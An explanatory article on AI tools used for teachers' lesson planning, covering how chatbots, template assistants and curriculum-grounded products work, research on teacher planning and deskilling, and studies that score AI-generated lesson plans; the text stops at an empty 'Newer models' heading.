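# General-purpose AI tools in lesson planning: generic output, weak curriculum alignment, one-shot prompting and the risk to teachers' skill

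## Lesson planning, curriculum frameworks and the AI tools teachers use

Lesson planning means deciding, before a class, what pupils should learn, which activities and materials to use, and how to find out whether the lesson worked. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many teachers have used AI tools for part of this work. Some use general-purpose chatbots, which are language-model assistants built for any task, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. Others use products made for schools, such as MagicSchool. About 60 per cent of American teachers use AI somewhere in their work, according to a 2026 Gallup finding reported in Edutopia's *With AI Lessons, Students Sense Your Absence*. It is much less settled whether the tools plan lessons well. Following that disagreement requires some knowledge of how teachers plan, which official documents they must follow, and what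 each kind of tool sends to the model.

### What planning a lesson involves

A lesson plan is a written outline of one class period. Formats differ between schools, but most plans give the subject, grade and length, the objectives (what pupils should know or be able to do by the end), the materials, a timed sequence of activities, and a check on learning. That check is often an exit ticket, a question or two that pupils answer before they leave.

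Each lesson has to fit with the lessons around it. Teachers group lessons into units of a few weeks, and schools or districts arrange the units into a year-long sequence so that each topic builds on earlier ones. A grade 8 lesson on photosynthesis (for pupils of 13 or 14) might follow two weeks on cells and come just before a lesson on how animals get energy from food. The teacher also plans around facts that appear in no document. Perhaps the class ran an experiment with pondweed last week, several pupils still believe that plants feed on soil, and the lab is free only on Thursdays.

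Instructional design is the general name for deciding what learners should learn, in what order and through which activities, and how to check that they learned it. The term is more common in military and workplace training than in schools, where most teachers would say "planning".

The best-known model of the process is ADDIE, a cycle of five steps: analyse, design, develop, implement and evaluate. Florida State University worked out an early version for the US Army in the 1970s. The designer analyses who the learners are and what they can already do, designs the objectives, assessment and order of activities, develops the materials, teaches the course, then evaluates the results and goes back to fix what failed. Teachers do a quick, informal version of this every week. AI tools are most obviously useful in the develop step, which produces text such as worksheets, slides and quizzes. The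 analyse step is harder to hand over because it depends mostly on the teacher's own knowledge of the class.

Backward design reverses the order in which many teachers plan. The American curriculum specialists Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe set it out in their 1998 book *Understanding by Design*. The teacher begins with the goal, then decides what evidence would show that pupils have reached it, and only then picks activities. For photosynthesis, the goal might be that pupils can explain where a tree's mass comes from (mostly carbon dioxide from the air, and water). The evidence might be a written explanation that uses data from an experiment. The teacher then drops any activity that does not help pupils write that explanation, however enjoyable it is. Wiggins and McTighe argued against planning that starts from a fun activity or the next chapter of the textbook. Teachers can easily fall back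 into that habit when a chatbot gives them ten activities on request.

### Curriculum frameworks and standards

Teachers rarely choose their goals freely. A curriculum framework is an official national or state document that sets out what pupils should learn, by subject and age. A standard is one numbered statement of expected learning within a framework. Massachusetts has 53 standards for grade 8 history and social science alone, as Klein (2025) reports in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans*.

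The codes follow a system. In the Common Core, the mathematics and English standards that most American states adopted or adapted, 5.NF.B.6 means grade 5, fractions, group B, sixth standard. It requires pupils to solve real-world problems that involve multiplying fractions and mixed numbers. The Next Generation Science Standards, a similar set for science, include a middle-school standard on photosynthesis, MS-LS1-6. Pupils must explain, from evidence, how photosynthesis moves matter and energy into and out of living things, so memorising the equation would not meet the standard.

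Teachers have to show that their lessons match the framework, which is usually called alignment. In the United States, federal law requires every state to adopt standards and test pupils against them, and many principals expect each lesson plan to list the codes of the standards it covers. In England, schools under local-authority control must by law teach the national curriculum. Alignment also matters to pupils, since a topic their teacher skipped may appear in the exam.

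Adding the right standards code to a lesson plan is easy, but the plan can still be badly aligned. Dylan Kane, who teaches middle-school mathematics in Colorado, says in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) that knowing the standards matters far less than knowing how they build on last year's and lead into later ones, or how to break a big standard into manageable pieces.

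### Three kinds of tool

A language model generates text piece by piece from the text it receives, called the prompt. Everything in a lesson plan it writes comes from either the prompt or patterns the model learned in training. It is therefore useful to compare tools by what ends up in the prompt, and a single request for a 45-minute grade 8 lesson on photosynthesis is enough to show the differences.

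Teachers type requests to a general-purpose chatbot in free text. Chen, Cheng and colleagues give a typical example in *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*: "Create a 45-minute lesson plan for 8th-grade science on photosynthesis." The company adds general instructions that the teacher doesn't see, but the model receives only these ten words about this particular lesson. It returns objectives, activities and an assessment, and it fills every gap (which state, what the class did last week, whether there is a lab) with something plausible. The teacher can then send a second message, such as "Add more hands-on activities", and the model revises the plan with the earlier exchange still in its prompt. A message and the model's reply make up one turn, so single-turn prompting means sending one request and taking the first reply without revision.

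A template-based assistant replaces the blank box with a form. The form in Microsoft's *Lesson Plan Creation with AI* requires a subject, grade, language and description of at least 20 characters. It also has a field for duration and optional places to attach files and select standards. Software of this kind inserts the teacher's entries into an instruction that its developers wrote in advance, then sends the whole thing to a general model. The teacher usually never sees that instruction. For the photosynthesis lesson, it might include several hundred words on measurable objectives, timings and headings, along with "grade 8", "photosynthesis" and "45 minutes".

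Chen and colleagues wrote a fixed instruction that defined student agency, roughly pupils' capacity to set goals and direct their own learning, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same user input as before. The resulting plans scored significantly higher on agency than plans from GPT-4 alone, from MagicSchool or from SchoolAI, a similar product. A template can thus improve a plan without any extra typing, but it also builds one developer's idea of a good lesson into the work of every teacher who fills in the form.

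In a step called retrieval, a curriculum-grounded tool fetches relevant passages from a chosen collection and places them in the prompt before the model starts writing. Claude for Teachers, from the AI company Anthropic, uses Knowledge Graph, a database of standards and teaching materials that belongs to Learning Commons, the education arm of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. According to Learning Commons, the teacher writes a request in plain language, and Claude first queries the database. It retrieves the exact wording of the state standard, the earlier standard that pupils need as a foundation, the smaller skills within the standard, and known misconceptions from vetted teaching materials. In a state that uses the Next Generation Science Standards, the model could then write the photosynthesis lesson from the full text of MS-LS1-6 and the grade 5 standard on plants getting what they need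 for growth chiefly from air and water. A plan written from that material is more likely to address the misconception that plants feed on soil. Aila, from England's Oak National Academy, works similarly with Oak's own lessons.

Teachers still need to check lessons produced with retrieval, because the model still composes them. OpenAI asks administrators to remind teachers that source grounding "does not guarantee accuracy". The database also has no information about the pondweed experiment or the Thursday lab, so the teacher still has to type in those details.

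One product can fall under more than one of these headings. MagicSchool has more than 80 tools, most with set fields, but also a free-text chatbot called Raina (Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues, *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*). A teacher can also do the retrieval by hand by pasting the text of a standard into plain ChatGPT.

### What the large AI companies offer teachers in late 2026

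OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025 and has made it free to verified US school staff through June 2028. Much of what it adds to an ordinary account has little to do with lesson design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers* lists a workspace for colleagues, controls for administrators and protections for student data, along with suggested prompts. The K–12 Educator plugin (K–12 means kindergarten to grade 12), introduced in August 2026, is more relevant. A plugin is a package of instructions, skills and connections to other software, and this one links ChatGPT to the Learning Commons database, according to OpenAI's *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026). Schools get the plugin with accounts that a district or institution manages, though Learning Commons notes that other ChatGPT users can install the database connection by itself.

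Anthropic introduced Claude for Teachers in July 2026, free for a year to verified US teachers who sign up by the end of June 2027. Anthropic connects it to the standards of all 50 states and to two published curricula, OpenSciEd for science and Illustrative Mathematics. It also supplies "skills", detailed written instructions for particular jobs, such as drafting a lesson or adapting one for pupils at different levels. A skill works much like a template's hidden instruction, except that Anthropic has published the text. Anthropic released a version for schools and districts in August.

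So far, the evidence that the database improves lessons comes from internal research by Anthropic and Learning Commons, Langreo reports. Learning Commons uses a language model to judge lesson plans against pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the standard appears word for word. That criterion checks wording, whereas Kane was worried about sequence, though other criteria cover teaching method and rigour. Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, tried the ready-made lesson-plan prompt and saw no difference from what OpenAI and Google offer. Riley is a sceptic and his trial was brief, so it does not settle much either. Anthropic plans to pilot an evaluation in Detroit's public schools, which should provide stronger evidence than both the internal research and Riley's trial.

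Google has put more effort into information about the class. Google Classroom, its software for posting assignments and grades, already had a lesson-plan outliner among its Gemini tools. Since June 2026 the Gemini chatbot has also been able to draw on a class's own assignments, grades and materials, as Mennuti (2026) announced in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*. A science teacher can ask it to find the two ideas that pupils missed most often in the last three assignments and suggest a review activity, which a database of standards would not make possible. The product is weaker on standards. In its guide for educators, Google advises teachers to paste in the standards they must cover, because Gemini does not have their particular state exam. Google is also piloting standards from several countries, including the UK, Japan and Brazil, but describes them as a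 way to tag assignments and track progress.

Microsoft's lesson-plan form is in Teach, a section of the Copilot app that also has tools for writing quizzes and rubrics and for matching an existing text to standards. The form is included in the education licence that many schools already hold, so they don't have to pay separately for Copilot.

The standards connections in ChatGPT and Claude cover American states. A teacher in Kenya or Poland has only the general model and whatever it learned about the local curriculum in training.

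### Four claims about these tools

Critics make four main claims about AI lesson planning. Researchers have tested them mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, which are weaker than the ones teachers can now use, so the model's age matters when interpreting any of the results.

One claim is that the output is generic, so a lesson plan would fit almost any class or school because nothing specific to the one it was written for shaped it. Learning Commons, which has an interest in the remedy, describes AI lessons that look reasonable at first but have vague placeholders where the pupils' actual misconceptions should be, and problems simpler than the standard requires.

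Another explanation is that general models do not represent curriculum frameworks. Sandra Liu Huang, the president of Learning Commons, told Langreo that without the database, "AI is guessing on those connections versus knowing". Kane disagrees in part. In his experience, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already fairly good at working out how standards connect when the teacher prompts them well, but mediocre when asked for a generic lesson attached to a standard's code.

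His answer leads into the claim that one-shot prompting, with a single request and a single reply, suits design badly because design depends on going back and changing things. Whether repeated revision produces better plans is a separate question from whether teachers with a full timetable will bother with it. There is already some reason to doubt that they will. Edutopia reports that in a trial with more than 500 teachers in Turkey, those who had an AI planning tool tended to use it just enough to generate a lesson.

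The last claim is that AI tools could deskill teachers. Deskilling is the loss of skill, in a person or an occupation, when someone or something else does the thinking part of the work. The fear is that teachers will only write prompts and will no longer be able to design a lesson on their own. Kane thinks the tools help skilled teachers a little and put newer ones at risk. If he is right, a tool could save time and produce decent plans this year but leave schools with fewer people who can tell a decent plan from a poor one.

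## What research on planning and skilled work predicts

Kane's worry about newer teachers depends on the idea that people learn to judge lessons by designing them. Research on such ideas goes back at least to the 1970s, when psychologists started watching teachers plan. At about the same time, sociologists and engineers asked what happens to skilled workers when a manager or a machine takes over the thinking. Their work leads to fairly definite predictions about what teachers will do with an AI planning tool. Some of these conflict, so evidence can help decide between them.

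### Planning as a cycle

In the mid-twentieth century, the standard advice to American trainee teachers came from the curriculum theorist Ralph Tyler: state the objectives, choose the learning experiences, put them in order, then decide how to evaluate them. For *A Study of Teacher Planning* (1977), Robert Yinger spent five months studying how one teacher of first- and second-grade pupils actually planned. He spent about forty full days in her classroom during the first twelve weeks, and she thought aloud while she planned. Later she worked through a planning simulation and sorted her pupils and activities into groups.

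The teacher Yinger studied planned around activities more than objectives. Each activity had a place, a duration, a sequence, materials and rules about how pupils should behave. She also relied on routines the class already knew, which made lessons more predictable and left her freer to respond to pupils. Yinger drew on studies of chess players, composers, artists and architects to describe her planning in three stages. In problem finding, the teacher considers her goals, experience and materials until she has a first idea worth pursuing. She then elaborates and adapts that idea over time. Finally, she teaches it, evaluates it and, if it works, makes it a routine.

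The ten-word photosynthesis request shows no sign of problem finding, the stage when a teacher might decide that the real difficulty is her pupils' belief that plants feed on soil. Some teachers will have worked this out before they type, and others will only do so when they read the reply and dislike it.

Yinger studied a single teacher, and anyone who thinks aloud for a researcher may plan more deliberately than usual. But Christopher Clark and Penelope Peterson reviewed the wider literature in 1986 and reached compatible conclusions. Teachers seldom followed Tyler's order, and what they wrote down was often little more than a list of reminders. They did most of their planning in their heads, where they had already imagined the lesson and knew what to cut if an experiment ran late. An AI tool supplies a written plan, usually a longer and tidier one than the teacher would have produced,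 but the teacher still has to imagine the lesson.

### Design as a conversation with materials

In *Learning to Design and Designing to Learn*, Donald Schön (1993) gave a general explanation of why designers revise their work. Herbert Simon had treated design as a search for solutions within constraints, but Schön thought that designers create many of the constraints as they work. They look at the situation, make a move, look at the result and move again. He called it "back-talk" when a half-finished design turns out to have a property that nobody planned.

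He and a colleague, Jeanne Bamberger, asked four students to make something they liked from each of three construction kits. One kit included flexible tubes, which two students ignored and another used as rigid beams. Only Rex bent them. He had built a three-dimensional cross and wanted to connect its six ends, but no rigid piece was the right size. The tubes were the wrong length too, so he worked out a way to join long and short ones. Nobody could have warned him about this problem in advance, because it arose only after he had built the cross.

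If lesson planning works like this, a longer first prompt can only help so much. For example, a teacher might draft a worksheet, see that the third question will baffle any pupil who thinks air weighs nothing, and go back to change the goal of the lesson. Schön's argument counts against accepting a chatbot's first reply, but not against using chatbots, since a teacher who reads a draft, objects to it and asks for something else is making the moves he described. His evidence is a handful of closely observed examples, and only experiments can show how much revision improves a lesson plan.

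In another of his exercises, the Silent Game, one player builds a structure that follows a private rule, and a second player has to continue it without either of them speaking. Fred, a computer scientist, built with LEGO and had odd angles in mind, but Turid, an architect, decided that the rule concerned wheels with nothing built on them. The players were surprised at how hard it was to work out a designer's intention from the object alone. A teacher who receives a complete lesson plan has a similar difficulty. If she can't tell why the worksheet comes before the experiment, she may swap them and spoil the lesson, or leave both alone because any change seems risky.

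### What a teacher has to know

Lee Shulman (1986), in *Those Who Understand*, called the knowledge that such decisions draw on pedagogical content knowledge, meaning knowledge of a subject in the form needed to teach it. It includes the best analogies, examples and demonstrations for a topic, and an understanding of what makes the topic hard, including the mistaken ideas pupils bring. Shulman wanted examiners to ask teachers what preadolescents are most likely to misunderstand about photosynthesis and how to overcome those misunderstandings. He thought such questions would separate a biology teacher from someone with a biology degree. He also expected teachers to know what pupils learn in the subject in earlier and later years, and what they are studying in other subjects now. Kane's point about standards codes concerns the links between years.

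Shulman (1987) described the steps by which teachers turn their own understanding into a lesson. They examine the text critically, find ways to represent its ideas, choose teaching methods, adapt the lesson to the kind of students they teach, and tailor it to the particular students in the room. Publishers and researchers have written a great deal about the earlier steps, so a language model can learn much of it in training, but nobody has published what a particular class got wrong last week. Stronger models should therefore keep improving at analogies and explanations, but they should improve much less at tailoring unless a teacher, or software such as Google Classroom, supplies information about the class.

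In *Using GenAI*, the British primary teacher Hannah Owen described how much of her own knowledge she needed to plan Year 5 science lessons (ages nine to ten) with ChatGPT. She asked for common misconceptions about friction and received eight, far too many for a session that revisited earlier work. She had hoped to extend her subject knowledge, but had to use what she already knew to choose among them. Some quiz questions depended on concepts the class had not met. An explanation of water resistance assumed too much even after she rewrote the prompt, and the images from her next request were so complex that they risked causing new misunderstandings, so she turned to other sources. This is one teacher's account of her own work with an older model. A current model would probably pitch the quiz better, but she would still have to choose which misconceptions mattered for her class.

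### Offloading, adapting and improvising

Teachers have long planned with materials that other people wrote. Brown and Edelson (2003), in *Teaching As Design*, studied how teachers used a global-warming project and identified three kinds of use. Teachers offload when they follow the materials closely, adapt when they keep part of the design and change the rest, and improvise when they rely little on the materials. One lesson can include all three. With an AI plan for photosynthesis, a teacher might offload by teaching it as written, adapt by replacing its experiment with last week's pondweed results, or improvise by abandoning it when a pupil asks whether trees breathe at night.

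Brown (2009), in *The Teacher-Tool Relationship*, developed the scheme around "pedagogical design capacity", a teacher's ability to see what the available resources offer and use them to build a lesson that serves her purpose. Offloading doesn't imply a lack of skill, since an expert may follow a published experiment to the letter to concentrate on her pupils' explanations, while a novice may improvise because he hasn't understood the materials.

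Amador, in *Mathematics Pedagogical Design Capacity*, applied the idea to mathematics teaching and asked how this capacity differs between planning and teaching. The difference matters for research on AI tools because a teacher could download a plan unchanged and then rework half of it during the lesson, and the software's logs would show only the offloading.

### Conception and execution

Brown's scheme does not address what happens when teachers offload for years, but theories of deskilling do. The best-known is in Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which draws on the "scientific management" of the engineer Frederick Taylor. Taylor advised managers to collect their skilled workers' know-how, move it into a planning office, and give each worker written instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. The office plans work that skilled workers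 used to plan themselves, and cheaper labour carries it out.

Braverman's argument is chiefly about jobs. A machinist may keep all his skills, but his employer no longer pays for them or trains anyone else in them. Later sociologists objected that Braverman underrated both workers' resistance and the new skills that new machines required.

Michael Apple, an American education scholar, applied the idea to schools. He argued that publishers were turning the curriculum into a commodity, sold as kits that included goals, materials, teaching steps and tests. The design of such a kit already settles most of what happens next, so nobody needs to supervise the teacher directly. Apple called this technical control. He thought teachers lost skill in planning and gained other skills, mainly in managing pupils, and he expected contradictory effects because teachers also resist.

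Apple and Susan Jungck later published a case study named after a remark about the unit it describes: "You Don't Have to Be a Teacher to Teach This Unit" (1990). An American school district wanted all its middle-school pupils to learn about computers. A few teachers wrote a unit with ready-made lessons, worksheets and tests, and others, many of them women with heavy workloads, taught it largely as written. Apple and Jungck reported that these teachers had mixed feelings, because the unit left them little to decide but spared them preparation they had no time for.

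*Under the Corporate Thumb*, a critique of commercial modules for technology classes, similarly argues that educators were surrendering responsibility for the curriculum to product companies. Its argument concerns authority, and the case study covers a single district. Neither work measured whether teachers afterwards planned worse on their own.

A teacher can ask a chatbot for any lesson and reject the result, whereas a kit delivers the same lesson to every school. Braverman's scheme fits template-based assistants better than chatbots, because the assistants' hidden instructions determine part of the lesson's design before the teacher begins. It fits best where a school requires teachers to use the tool and cuts their planning time to match.

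### Checking work that one no longer practises

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a related worry about industrial plants and flight decks. Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator. They then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but the operator no longer gets the practice needed to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does knowledge, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Bainbridge held that operators build this knowledge only by acting and seeing whether the action worked. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

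Monitoring does little to maintain those skills. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and operators who must log readings can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge observed that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks that feel. A teacher who first reads an AI plan just before class is in a similar position because she has skipped the mental rehearsal that Clark and Peterson's review describes. Bainbridge also cited a study in which computer assistance made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Experienced teachers who can plan a familiar lesson in ten minutes might have the same problem with AI plans.

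The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* extends Bainbridge's argument to people who check the output of language models. The argument only partly fits teachers, because an operator waits for a rare fault, whereas a teacher uses the whole plan within days and soon sees whether it worked with pupils. But a teacher learns more from a failed analogy if she chose it herself and had a reason to think it would help. Faults are also becoming rarer as models improve, and Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. By that reasoning, a study in which teachers caught a 2024 model's mistakes gives little assurance that they would catch a 2026 model's.

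Her proposed remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A school could similarly ask teachers to plan a few lessons a month without AI, or to sketch a lesson before they open the tool.

### Reasons to expect less harm

Few teachers have ever designed every lesson from scratch, although arguments about deskilling tend to compare AI planning with that practice. Around 1980, the researcher Gail McCutcheon found that American elementary teachers relied heavily on the textbook's teacher's guide for their daily lessons. Departments in English schools share schemes of work, which set out a term's lessons in order. For many teachers, a chatbot replaces another outside source, and such sources have not reduced teachers to carrying out other people's plans. When American reformers of the 1950s and 1960s tried to write "teacher-proof" courses, teachers changed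 them anyway. But a textbook provides a sequence for the whole year, and a teacher who replaces it with separately generated lessons has to work out that sequence herself.

Materials can also build teachers' skill. In 2005, Elizabeth Davis and Joseph Krajcik set out how to write "educative" curriculum materials, which are meant to teach the teacher as well as the pupils. They argued that a good teacher's guide helps teachers anticipate what pupils may think, explains the subject matter, shows how units connect across the year, and gives the reasons for its design so that teachers can adapt it sensibly. In the Silent Game, Turid had no access to Fred's reasons. A chatbot could do more than a printed guide, since a teacher can ask it why the worksheet comes first and then ask follow-up questions. But teachers have to want to know, and a finished plan that gives no reasons doesn't prompt them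 to ask.

Some teachers may also have little design skill to lose. Henriksen, Woo and Mishra (2024) write that teacher education has often struggled to prepare teachers to solve problems and design learning. *Planning Backward to Go Forward* (Boozer and Carlson, 2015) cites scholars who think that preparation programmes do not teach trainees to plan well. Both sources argue for better training in design, so their claims are weaker evidence than a measurement would be. If they are right, a new teacher's realistic alternative to an AI plan may be a weak plan or a borrowed one. But if colleges don't teach design, most teachers must learn it by planning in their first years on the job, and AI tools could take away that practice.

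A teacher who spends an hour less on slides could use it to mark work or sit with a pupil who is falling behind, and she would gain information about her class that no tool has. She could also lose the hour to extra duties. The teachers Apple and Jungck studied relied on the packaged unit because they were already overloaded, and an AI tool does not change who controls the timetable.

### Predictions about edits, experience and removing the tool

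The theories differ on how teachers will edit AI plans. If Yinger and Schön are right, teachers who are really designing will return to a draft more than once and will sometimes change the goal. If Apple is right, busy teachers will make few changes, mostly to timings and formatting, and fewer still as the tool becomes routine. Bainbridge's argument also implies that edits will decline, and that teachers will miss errors, which researchers could test by planting errors in AI plans and counting how many get through. Brown's scheme makes few edits hard to interpret, because a skilled teacher may offload work to the plan on purpose. Counting edits therefore cannot separate healthy use from deskilling. Researchers need to know what teachers changed, whether they changed less over time, and what they did in the classroom.

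Shulman's account implies that experts will change the substance of an AI-generated plan, by replacing an analogy or cutting a misconception that their pupils don't hold, while novices will change the surface. A tool that supplies common misconceptions and examples should therefore improve novices' written plans most, since novices know fewer of these themselves. Experts may save less time if they plan the lesson in their heads and then check the AI version against that plan. Davis and Krajcik's work suggests that novices will learn from the tool only if it explains its suggestions and they read the explanations. On Bainbridge's argument, the teachers at risk are those who start their careers with AI, since experienced colleagues can draw for some years on what they learned by planning by hand.

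The predictions differ most on what happens when teachers lose access to the tool. If teachers have lost skill, long-term users should design worse lessons without it than similar teachers who never had it, and the gap should be widest among those who never planned any other way. If the tool worked as educative material, former users should do at least as well as those who never had it. If it only replaced the textbook, former users should go back to the textbook and little should change.

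A fair test of skill loss would judge how well teachers plan lessons without AI as well as how quickly, because anyone is slower without a familiar tool. It would also include observing how teachers handle unexpected questions in class, which draws on the mental part of planning. It would have to run for years because Bainbridge's mechanism works through disuse and the replacement of one generation by the next, so a trial of a few weeks that found no loss would be weak evidence against it. Even a long trial could miss the change Braverman described, in which teachers can still design a good lesson but their schools no longer give them the time to do it.

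## Studies that score AI-generated lesson plans

A teacher who uses an AI-generated plan unchanged has, in Brown and Edelson's terms, offloaded the whole design. Several research teams have evaluated such plans by sending a chatbot a request, keeping the first reply and scoring it against a rubric, a list of criteria for judging quality. They don't watch anyone teach the plans, so their results can't show what a skilled teacher would do with them. These studies are still the most direct test of the claim that the output is generic.

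### Civics lessons from three chatbots

Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, used chatbots to generate lesson plans for all 53 standards in the Massachusetts grade 8 civics curriculum. They first asked ten local history teachers how they would phrase such a request. Most wrote one broad sentence, and only two said they would follow it up. The researchers therefore gave each chatbot two short prompts per standard and kept the first reply. One prompt took the form "Write a lesson plan for The Articles of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion", and the other asked for a "highly interactive" lesson plan on the same topic.

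The researchers ran the prompts in August 2024 on ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini produced no plans for seven standards, including ones on elections and political protest, because Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections that year. That left 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

The team labelled each activity with a level of Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used scale of thinking skills, and counted the top three levels as higher-order thinking. The coders went by what pupils would actually do, because the chatbots often used the word "analyze" for tasks that only required pupils to explain something. When a section offered several options, the coders gave it the level of the most demanding one.

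| Bloom level | An example from the plans | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Say what you know about elections, then watch a slide presentation | 45% |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 21% |
| Apply | Act out a protest in a role the teacher assigns | 24% |
| Analyse | Study how political cartoons portray civic and private life | 4% |
| Evaluate | Judge from primary sources how far Native American ideas shaped US government | 2% |
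| Create | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional protections | 4% |

Only 213 activities (10 per cent) were at the higher levels, or about two for every three plans. The "highly interactive" prompt changed little. In Gemini's plans, the share of "remember" activities fell from 61 to 43 per cent, but explaining and applying made up most of the difference, and the share at "create" fell from 9 to 8 per cent. Copilot's plans hardly changed.

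The researchers also looked for multicultural content, using a four-level scale by the education scholar James Banks that runs from mentioning a few heroes to having pupils act on a social problem. A plan that only used the phrase "civil rights" scored zero. By this measure, 94 per cent of activities had no multicultural content, and nearly all the rest added an example to a conventional account without changing it.

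That percentage is a share of individual activities. Klein reports that between 23 and 27 per cent of each chatbot's lesson plans included some such content, mostly where the standard itself concerned a particular group. An article in Fast Company Middle East wrongly gives 6 per cent, the activity figure, as the share of lessons. Readers will differ on how much multicultural content a lesson about the state legislature needs, but some omissions are clearly failures to cover the topic. One ChatGPT plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

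The plans also had nearly the same structure whatever the topic. They opened with an introduction or warm-up, moved through about four activities, and closed with a summary, a reflection and usually an assessment. A lesson on how the three branches of government relate followed the same sequence as a lesson on political protest. Gemini included one activity, in which pupils invent and analyse a hypothetical scenario, in 15 plans.

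This result is the most relevant to the criticism that the output is generic, because an activity that fits 15 topics is barely tailored to any of them. A repeated structure isn't bad in itself. The teacher Yinger studied used familiar routines so that she could attend to her pupils. But she had chosen those routines for her class, which a teacher who accepts the tool's first reply has not done.

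### What a template changes

Chen and colleagues tested whether the hidden instructions in template-based assistants lead to better lesson plans. They compared plain GPT-4 with MagicSchool and SchoolAI on six grade 8 topics, two each from mathematics, science and history. Each tool wrote five plans per topic, 90 in all. The researchers scored the plans for student agency and sorted the classroom talk in them into five types, from rote repetition to dialogue that builds a shared understanding.

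All three tools produced teacher-centred lesson plans. In them, pupils often worked in groups, shared ideas and solved problems, but they seldom set goals, took the initiative or shared authority with the teacher. Many MagicSchool plans had the teacher hand out a worksheet and "ask students to work quietly". The most common type of talk was rote and followed a predictable order: a real-world scenario, definitions and worked examples from the teacher, then a summary of the key ideas. Discussion mostly meant pairs or small groups answering the teacher's questions, and GPT-4's plans tended to end discussions without follow-up questions.

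The higher-scoring plans that GPT-4 wrote from the researchers' own instruction had fewer teacher-led quizzes and asked pupils to assess themselves and one another, choose research topics and presentation formats, and take on different roles. GPT-4 could therefore write such lessons but did not do so by default. The gain is less meaningful than its size suggests, because Chen and colleagues based the instruction on the same definition of agency that they used for scoring. They also wrote an instruction for classroom talk, but for that they describe sample plans and report no scores.

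### What the rubrics count as good

Both studies favour lessons in which pupils investigate, choose and debate, and many researchers would dispute that preference. In 2006 the psychologists Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that novices learn more when a teacher explains new material and works through examples, because people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. In their view, a good first lesson on checks and balances could well consist of a quick recall quiz, a clear presentation, guided practice and a summary.

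Trust and colleagues would have coded the quiz and the presentation as "remember", because pupils only recall and listen. Chen and colleagues would have called much of the rest rote. Supporters of inquiry reply that it can include plenty of guidance, and a 2023 review by Ton de Jong and colleagues recommended combining inquiry with explicit teaching. A rubric that gives explicit teaching the lowest marks favours inquiry, so a low score on it doesn't show that pupils would learn less.

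Smaller scoring choices also affect the results. Trust and colleagues placed debates and simulations at "apply", a lower-order level, when the teacher assigned the issue or the roles, although many teachers would consider a debate about civil rights demanding work. They also gave a five-minute icebreaker the same weight as a half-hour project. A plan with a warm-up, a presentation, one substantial debate and a closing reflection would score badly on a count of activities even if the debate took most of the lesson.

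In Gemini's plans, 85 per cent of homework and extension activities were scored as higher-order, against 9 per cent of class activities. Gemini often listed several homework ideas under one heading, and the scoring rule gave the whole list the level of its hardest idea. The gap between homework and classwork is therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though the homework was still useful to a teacher, who could pick the hardest idea.

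Neither study included plans by teachers, so the results don't show whether 10 per cent is low for a civics lesson. Trust and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of the taxonomy. They also cite several studies that rated materials from the online marketplace Teachers Pay Teachers as low to moderate in quality. Many teachers would otherwise use materials like those, and the chatbots' plans may have been no worse.

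*SciEval* (2026), a paper on the automatic scoring of science materials, cites studies in which reviewers found established rubrics hard to use reliably. It adds that existing collections consist mostly of good plans, with too few poor or borderline ones to train software to tell them apart. Even so, some teams now use a language model to do the scoring. *ELMES* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one to score models on four educational tasks, including writing lesson plans that combine several subjects, and reported that the models were weak at personalisation and at adapting to context. *Elmes* (2026), a paper with almost the same name, used human experts as a check, who graded plans on 15 dimensions without knowing which model had written them. Both papers treat lesson planning as a single request and reply, so a model could score higher without getting better at revising a plan with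 a teacher.

### Why the defaults are generic

Trust and colleagues' prompts named a topic but no grade, lesson length or state, although the sample requests from the teachers they had consulted did give a grade and sometimes a length. The model fills in whatever a prompt leaves out with what is common in its training text. For the ten-word photosynthesis request, that might mean opening with a question about what plants need, presenting the equation on slides, having pupils label a diagram and finishing with an exit ticket, all of which would suit almost any class. The pondweed experiment is a less common choice, and nothing in the prompt makes it more likely.

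Common lesson materials are often undemanding. Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, attributes the recall-heavy objectives in AI plans to the textbooks, worksheets and curriculum documents in the training text. Kessner and Kaka (2025), in *Bots and Beginners*, suspect that the internet holds many poor social studies lessons. Neither study could inspect the training text, so these are reasonable guesses. Companies also train their models further on people's ratings of replies, which probably pushes plans in the same direction, since a rater who knows nothing about the class will tend to prefer a plan that covers every heading.

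A template's fields mostly identify a place in the curriculum. Entries such as "Grade 8", "photosynthesis", "45 minutes" and a standard's code could apply to thousands of classrooms. The hidden instruction is also the same for every teacher, which can make plans more alike. This would explain why MagicSchool and SchoolAI plans had the same teacher-centred pattern as GPT-4's.

"Generic" therefore covers two separate faults. Plans resemble one another, which a better model or prompt can reduce, and they fit the class poorly, as Shulman's account predicts. The studies above test for the first fault but could hardly test for the second, because the researchers did not describe a particular class for the plan to fit.

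### Newer models

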